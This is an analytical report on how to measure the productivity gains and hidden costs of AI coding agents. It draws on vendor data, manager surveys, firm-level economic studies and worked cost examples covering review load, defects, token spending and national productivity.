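Lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate because agents write a lot. Among the longest Claude Code sessions, Jellyfish found that those with little human intervention produced about 11 times as many net lines as closely supervised ones. Jellyfish reads this as higher productivity, but it didn't measure whether the lines were needed. An agent that solves a 40-line problem in 400 lines scores ten times higher on this measure and leaves people more code to maintain.

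At DX's customers, the share of code written by AI rose from 24 percent in late 2025 to 52.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, the share of engineers' time spent on new features rose only from 57 to 58 percent. If a developer writes 900 lines by hand and an agent adds 1,000 lines of unnecessary tests, the AI share is 53 percent, but the developer has saved no time. The AI share also depends on how the tools work. Faros finds that developers now accept 60 percent of AI-written code, up from 20 percent, largely because agents apply their edits directly.

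Counts of merged changes rise when developers split the same work into more pieces. Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem in a study of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's Codex, whose code is public. Three frontier models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. Splitting a change should leave the total hours about the same. A small but growing share of contributors' days produced more than 24 hours of estimated work. If the models estimate well, these hours measure the labour replaced, but not whether customers want the resulting features.

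Release figures depend on what a team counts as a release. DX reports that most groups of its customers now release software more often, while Faros finds 11 percent fewer releases a week among the tenth of its customers that track them. A team can release more often by shipping one feature in five parts, or release sooner by skipping review, without giving customers anything more.

A team's defect rate can stay the same while it produces more defects. If a team keeps reversing 4 percent of its merged changes but goes from 100 merges to 200, reversals rise from four to eight. Counting reversals also misses faults that developers fix with a new change or that nobody has found yet. Studies that also count bug fixes, as Sarkar's does, can still miss slower damage of the kind that He and colleagues measured, such as code that becomes harder to follow.

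Reported hours saved depend on developers' own estimates, which can be wrong. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Heavy AI users in DX's data say they save more than six hours a week, worth about $2,400 a month at $92 an hour. But DX's customers report no clear increase in how fast their teams deliver. The saved time may go into meetings, longer reviews or less important work.

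Token use is an input, and rewarding it makes all the other measures harder to interpret. The Pragmatic Engineer's *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* reports that Salesforce expects staff to use at least $170 of tokens a month and flags those who don't. Some developers responded by asking Claude or Cursor to build things unrelated to their jobs, with no intention of shipping them. Others looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If a thousand developers each wasted $170 a month, they would add about $2 million a year to a company's bill, and an analyst would see the extra spending as strong adoption.

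### Who pays for the extra code

Each additional change needs a reviewer, and the company that ordered double output ended up with more changes than people had time to review. Faros reports that the median wait before a review starts rose 157 percent. It also reports that review time rose 441 percent, but that includes hours when the change sat untouched, so it doesn't mean reviewers worked five times as long.

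The extra working hours can still cost more than the tool. Suppose a team of ten goes from 14.2 to 19.4 merged changes a week, the medians in DX's report, and each review takes an hour instead of half an hour because changes have nearly doubled in size, as they have among DX's customers. Weekly review time then rises from 7.1 hours to 19.4. At $92 an hour, the additional 12.3 hours a week cost about $4,900 a month, or $490 per developer, more than twice the average Claude Code bill.

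Companies can avoid some of that cost by reviewing less. Faros finds that 31 percent more changes are merged with no review by either a person or an AI. AI agents now review a quarter of all changes, which saves people's time if the agents catch the same faults people would.

Faults missed in review turn up in testing or reach customers. According to Faros, tasks spend 34 percent longer in testing, and bugs per developer rose 54 percent. In DX's data, the share of changes that cause a failure has risen by nearly two percentage points at some companies; the benchmark is 4 percent. A company that went from merging 100 changes a month with a 4 percent failure rate to merging 137 with a 6 percent rate would go from four failures a month to about eight. If each failure takes three people four hours to repair, the four additional failures would cost about $4,400 a month.

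Maintenance costs come later and are harder to trace. Faros reports that code churn, the number of lines deleted for each line added, rose 861 percent. A team that used to delete 5 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 48. Developers may be throwing away poor AI code soon after merging it, which would waste the money spent writing and reviewing it. Or they may be using AI to clear out old code that they never had time to replace. Faros concedes that its data fit both explanations. A company can tell them apart only by checking how old the deleted lines are.

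In DX's surveys, developers' rating of how easily they can understand and modify code improved by 3.8 percent over the year to June 2026, while their confidence that a change won't break something fell by 6.1 percent. AI can explain unfamiliar code well, but the developer reading it may have less idea of what else depends on it.

Some teams seem to limit these problems. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) finds that quality suffered less after adoption in projects that share written instructions for their AI tools. Jellyfish reports that developers who put the most work into such files merged 2.3 more changes a week, compared with 0.7 more for those who did a little. Faros, however, finds that teams with strong engineering practices before AI saw the same decline in quality as everyone else. Good habits from before AI may not be enough if nobody tells the agent about them. Teams that write careful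 instructions are probably careful in other ways too, so the files may not be the cause of their better results.

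## What managers report, and what shows up in the results of whole firms

Software teams merge more code with AI, but the companies that pay for the tools also need lower costs or higher revenue. Most managers expect to keep raising their AI budgets, and most engineers who use agents say they get more done. Far fewer managers can identify a profit from AI, and economists who study whole firms find small gains or none.

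### What managers and engineers say

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. At organisations with more than $1 billion of revenue, 31 percent of respondents said their employer had moved past trials and was scaling up coding agents, compared with about 20 percent across organisations of all sizes. One respondent in five said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said these costs had limited its use of coding agents. Even so, 60 percent expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

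Only 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any of their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. The question covers all AI, not just coding tools, and asks whether AI contributed to profit, not how much. A company whose gain from AI grew from 0.1 to 4 percent of its profit would give the same answer in both years.

Tinkoff and colleagues also asked about individual business functions. Among organisations that use AI in software engineering, 33 percent of respondents said it had cut that function's costs in the past year, and 31 percent said it had raised revenue. The share reporting cost cuts was higher for supply chain management, at 41 percent, although companies spend far more on AI for coding.

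McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits if managers decide they need to redesign how people work as well as buy tools. Tinkoff and colleagues support that advice with survey answers from 92 "high performers", respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of operating profit. They were twice as likely as other respondents to report scaling coding agents. But people who are enthusiastic about AI may answer both questions favourably, and profitable companies can more easily afford the tools.

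Spending plans are even more uniform in Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026). The venture capital firm, which invests in software companies, surveyed 100 technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Ninety-eight were increasing AI spending and two were holding it flat. Fifty-three percent saw a clear return from AI somewhere in the company, and 53 percent of those, or about 28 leaders, named software development as the best area.

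Few of them can back this up with consistent measurements. Only 6 percent had one method for calculating the return across the company, and 14 percent saw no measurable return yet. Nearly a third measured return by token consumption, which is a cost.

Engineers give the most favourable answers. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 554 engineers and technical managers in the US and UK in April and May. Ninety-one percent said agents had improved or revolutionised their productivity, while 80 percent said the cost of tokens and computing limited their use. Temporal sells software that keeps long-running programs and agents working when something fails. Its product is meant to solve the two obstacles respondents named most often, which were keeping track of an agent's progress and debugging.

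Temporal surveyed only people who already used agents, which inflates the 91 percent. Suppose 100 engineers try an agent, 40 give up, and 55 of the remaining 60 say it helps. A survey of those 60 would report 92 percent, but the agent helped only 55 percent of those who tried it.

### Building software instead of buying it

Coding agents can also save money by replacing software that a company would otherwise buy. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with agentic coding tools. The share was 41 percent in technology companies and 17 percent in the public sector.

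In Temporal's survey, 92 percent of respondents had tried to rebuild software they used to buy. The two figures differ so much partly because Temporal counted failed attempts too and surveyed only users of agents. Neither survey shows how much money the companies saved or whether the replacements lasted.

Battery Ventures found that companies had become warier of long software contracts. Respondents said 29 percent of their contracts now run for more than two years, down from 64 percent historically. The change hurts the kind of company that Battery Ventures invests in, so the firm has little reason to exaggerate it. Buyers may be signing shorter contracts to keep their options open, without having built any software themselves.

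Building software in-house can cost more than a company's accounts show. Suppose a company cancels a $120,000-a-year subscription and has its developers build a replacement with agents. At $92 an hour, 300 hours of building cost $27,600 and 20 hours a month of upkeep cost $22,080 a year. With $5,000 of tokens, the company saves about $65,000 in the first year. If upkeep takes 109 hours a month instead, upkeep alone costs about as much as the subscription did. In both cases, the accounts would show the full $120,000 as a saving on software. The developers' salaries stay the same, so the accounts would leave out the value of the other work they could have done.

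### Whether managers spend what they plan

Managers who planned to spend more on AI in 2026 were mostly right about the direction. The heaviest spenders in Ramp's payment records spent about three times as much per employee in October as in January. But McKinsey's respondents gave their answers just before the July peak. Since then, total spending has barely grown and engineering teams' spending has fallen. A company could raise its annual budget and still spend less each month from August on.

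In surveys of US finance chiefs reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the median firm had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or about $25 per employee a month. The median paying firm in Ramp's data spent $16 per employee in October. The two figures are roughly consistent, because the planned investment also includes items that Ramp's index may not count, such as a company's own development work.

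Firms' plans seem to overstate how many will start buying AI. The Richmond Fed (2025), which helps run the same survey, reported that about 80 percent of small firms expected to invest in AI in 2026. Among Ramp's customers, which adopt technology faster than most firms, 56.8 percent were paying for AI in October. Some firms that expected to invest may use free tools or count staff time as an investment.

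Managers also expected AI to spread and shrink workforces faster than it did. A Battery Ventures chart shows companies adopting generative AI more slowly than they had forecast, although the firm claims they keep beating their own timetables. At one point, the highest forecast was that 79 percent of companies would be using it in live operations, but the actual share was 37 percent. In 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14 percent said it had.

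However, managers have underestimated their AI bills. Uber and other companies spent a year's AI budget within months, and Cohn (2026), in *CFOs spending heavily on AI*, reports that many finance leaders worry about going over theirs. CPA Practice Advisor's *Economic Confidence Improves but Businesses Pull Back on Spending Plans* describes a survey of US executives and accountants in which projected spending on IT as a whole softened in the third quarter. None of these surveys compares a company's plans with its later payments, which would directly test whether the plans predict spending.

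### Executives' estimates of the gain

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a central bank survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, 89 percent of executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives on average expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the US expected 2.25 percent.

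The central banks in the US and UK recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues cite research showing that up to 80 percent of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups can be impostors. But their own survey predates most of the spending on coding agents, since Anthropic's revenue was 3.6 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first. It also covers every industry and every use of AI, so it includes companies that write little code, such as restaurant chains.

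The finance chiefs were more positive. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them at about the same time. On average, the finance chiefs thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and would raise it by 3 percent in 2026. The researchers also calculated productivity gains from the finance chiefs' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and staffing. These gains were about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

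The finance chiefs gave two different figures for the same gain. Baslandze and colleagues think the larger one probably includes improvements that have yet to bring in revenue. The finance chiefs may also have overestimated the effect, as the developers in METR's study did when they felt faster but took longer.

Even the smaller gain could pay for modest spending. The median firm had revenue of $46 million, so a gain of 0.4 percent with the same staff would bring in $184,000. The firm would recover a $35,000 investment if it kept 19 percent of that revenue after other costs. This rough calculation combines medians from different firms and compares a 2025 gain with 2026 spending. It is also a poor guide to software companies that spend thousands of dollars per employee.

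### Products, staffing and revenue per employee

If coding agents help companies, those companies should be launching more products. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in their use. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. During 2025, the share of new apps that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

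The number of successful apps can rise even as the success rate falls. If launches doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the success rate fell from 21 to 14 percent, the number of apps with at least ten ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. But total use was flat, so those apps mostly divided the same attention, and their developers as a group probably earned little extra income.

Companies have not cut many staff because of AI either. Baslandze and colleagues estimate from the finance chiefs' answers that AI will reduce total US employment by less than 0.4 percent in 2026. The finance chiefs expect skilled technical staff, including engineers, to make up a larger share of their employees, so few companies seem to be cutting developers to pay for coding tools.

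Layoffs can complicate the evidence because they can raise revenue per employee even if AI contributes nothing. For example, a company with $200 million of revenue and 1,000 employees has revenue of $200,000 per employee. If it lays off 50 people and its revenue holds up for a year, the figure rises to about $210,500. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes research that found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI, but did find one between productivity and layoffs tied to AI announcements.

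The best evidence of a gain comes from *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), which measured firms' investment in AI by how many of their employees had AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not over the previous decade. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) puts the difference at about one percentage point a year. Babina and colleagues attribute the faster growth to knowledge that firms build up by working with AI.

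Their measure does not count a company that buys Claude Code for the developers it already has. Firms that can attract AI specialists may also have been growing faster for other reasons. Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different measures of AI use can lead to different conclusions.

A field experiment with 515 startups supports the same conclusion. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that Kim, Kim and Koning found that access to the tools was not enough, and that firms gained when their teams learned where to reorganise work around AI. A company could therefore spend as much on AI tools as its competitor and get much less for it.

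### The wider economy

US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but economists disagree about how much AI has contributed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent rise probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes much of the rise to companies shedding workers they had kept on after 2020 in the hope of a rebound. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

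Others think the gains have begun. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), a Stanford expert argues that the US is entering a "harvest phase". In this view, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while companies spend money and time learning a technology, then rising once they know how to use it. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first saw no gain in the national figures but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision. Managers increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), though they have an interest in sounding modern.

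National statistics are unlikely to settle the question for coding tools. The US accounts have no separate line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) had to estimate its effect indirectly in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Their main model shows a productivity gain, but an alternative version gives weaker support. The amounts are also small relative to the economy. Even if all of Menlo's $34 billion a year were American and every dollar produced three dollars of value, the total would be about 0.3 percent of US output, which exceeds $30 trillion a year.

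### How a real gain can be missing from the accounts

Savings from AI coding tools are hard to see in a whole firm's results because programming is only part of a developer's job and developers are only part of a company's costs. Suppose a company has $100 million of revenue and 52 developers, who cost about $10 million a year. If AI saves each developer 18 hours a month, the gain METR measured for its returning developers, the company gains 0.9 percent of revenue after paying for tools that cost $200 a month per developer, or 0.1 percent if they cost $1,500. A company whose revenue normally moves by 5 percent a year would struggle to detect either gain. The saved hours also have to become something customers pay for, and review or testing may delay that.

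Competition can pass the whole gain to customers. Suppose a software agency charges $100,000 per project and spends $80,000 of that on labour. AI cuts the labour cost to $64,000. Its competitors make the same saving, and the price falls to $80,000, which keeps the margin at 20 percent. The same staff can now finish five projects in the time four used to take. Five projects at the new price bring in $400,000 and a profit of $80,000, the same as four did at the old price. Revenue per employee stays the same although each employee produces 25 percent more, and the agency also has to pay for its AI tools.

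Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, possibly because sellers have added AI features. This suggests that large savings from AI coding tools have not yet reached customers, unless the new features are worth more than the price increase.

Replacing purchased software can even make the gain look like a loss. When a company cancels a $120,000 subscription, its costs fall, but the seller's revenue falls by the same amount. Statisticians usually value software that a company writes for itself at its production cost, so a replacement built for $30,000 adds only $30,000 to measured output.

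### Telling a hidden gain from no gain

These explanations could be used to excuse any disappointing result, so they are useful only if evidence could prove them wrong. A company may see no gain because there is none. Its developers may feel faster than they are, write code that nobody needs, or spend the saved time checking and repairing what agents produce. The table lists evidence that a company or researcher could look for.

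| Why a real gain might not show | What the data should show if so | What they should show if there is no gain |
|---|---|---|
| Review or testing holds up finished work | More useful releases once the company adds reviewers | No more useful releases after the backlog clears |
| Customers receive the savings | Lower prices, or better software for the same price | The same software at the same price |
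| In-house software replaces purchases | Subscription savings larger than the cost of building and upkeep | Upkeep costs that use up the savings |
| Revenue arrives late | Early adopters pulling ahead of similar firms that adopted later | Early and late adopters staying level |

Delay is the hardest explanation to test because coding agents have spread only recently. McKinsey's 37 percent figure stayed flat while the share of AI-using organisations that had scaled the technology rose from 38 to 44 percent. This is evidence against a quick payoff, but most of the growth in spending on coding agents came after autumn 2025. A product that a team began with agents in the spring of 2026 may not bring in a full year's revenue until 2027 or later.

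Companies with many product teams could randomly give some teams a larger token budget, then compare revenue, customer losses, repair costs and new hires over a year or two. Token counts and merged changes would help explain the result but should not be used to judge success. Few companies have enough teams for such a test to detect a gain of 1 percent, so researchers would need to combine results from many companies. Researchers could also link payment records like Ramp's to company accounts to see whether firms that spent more on coding tools later earned more than similar firms that spent less.
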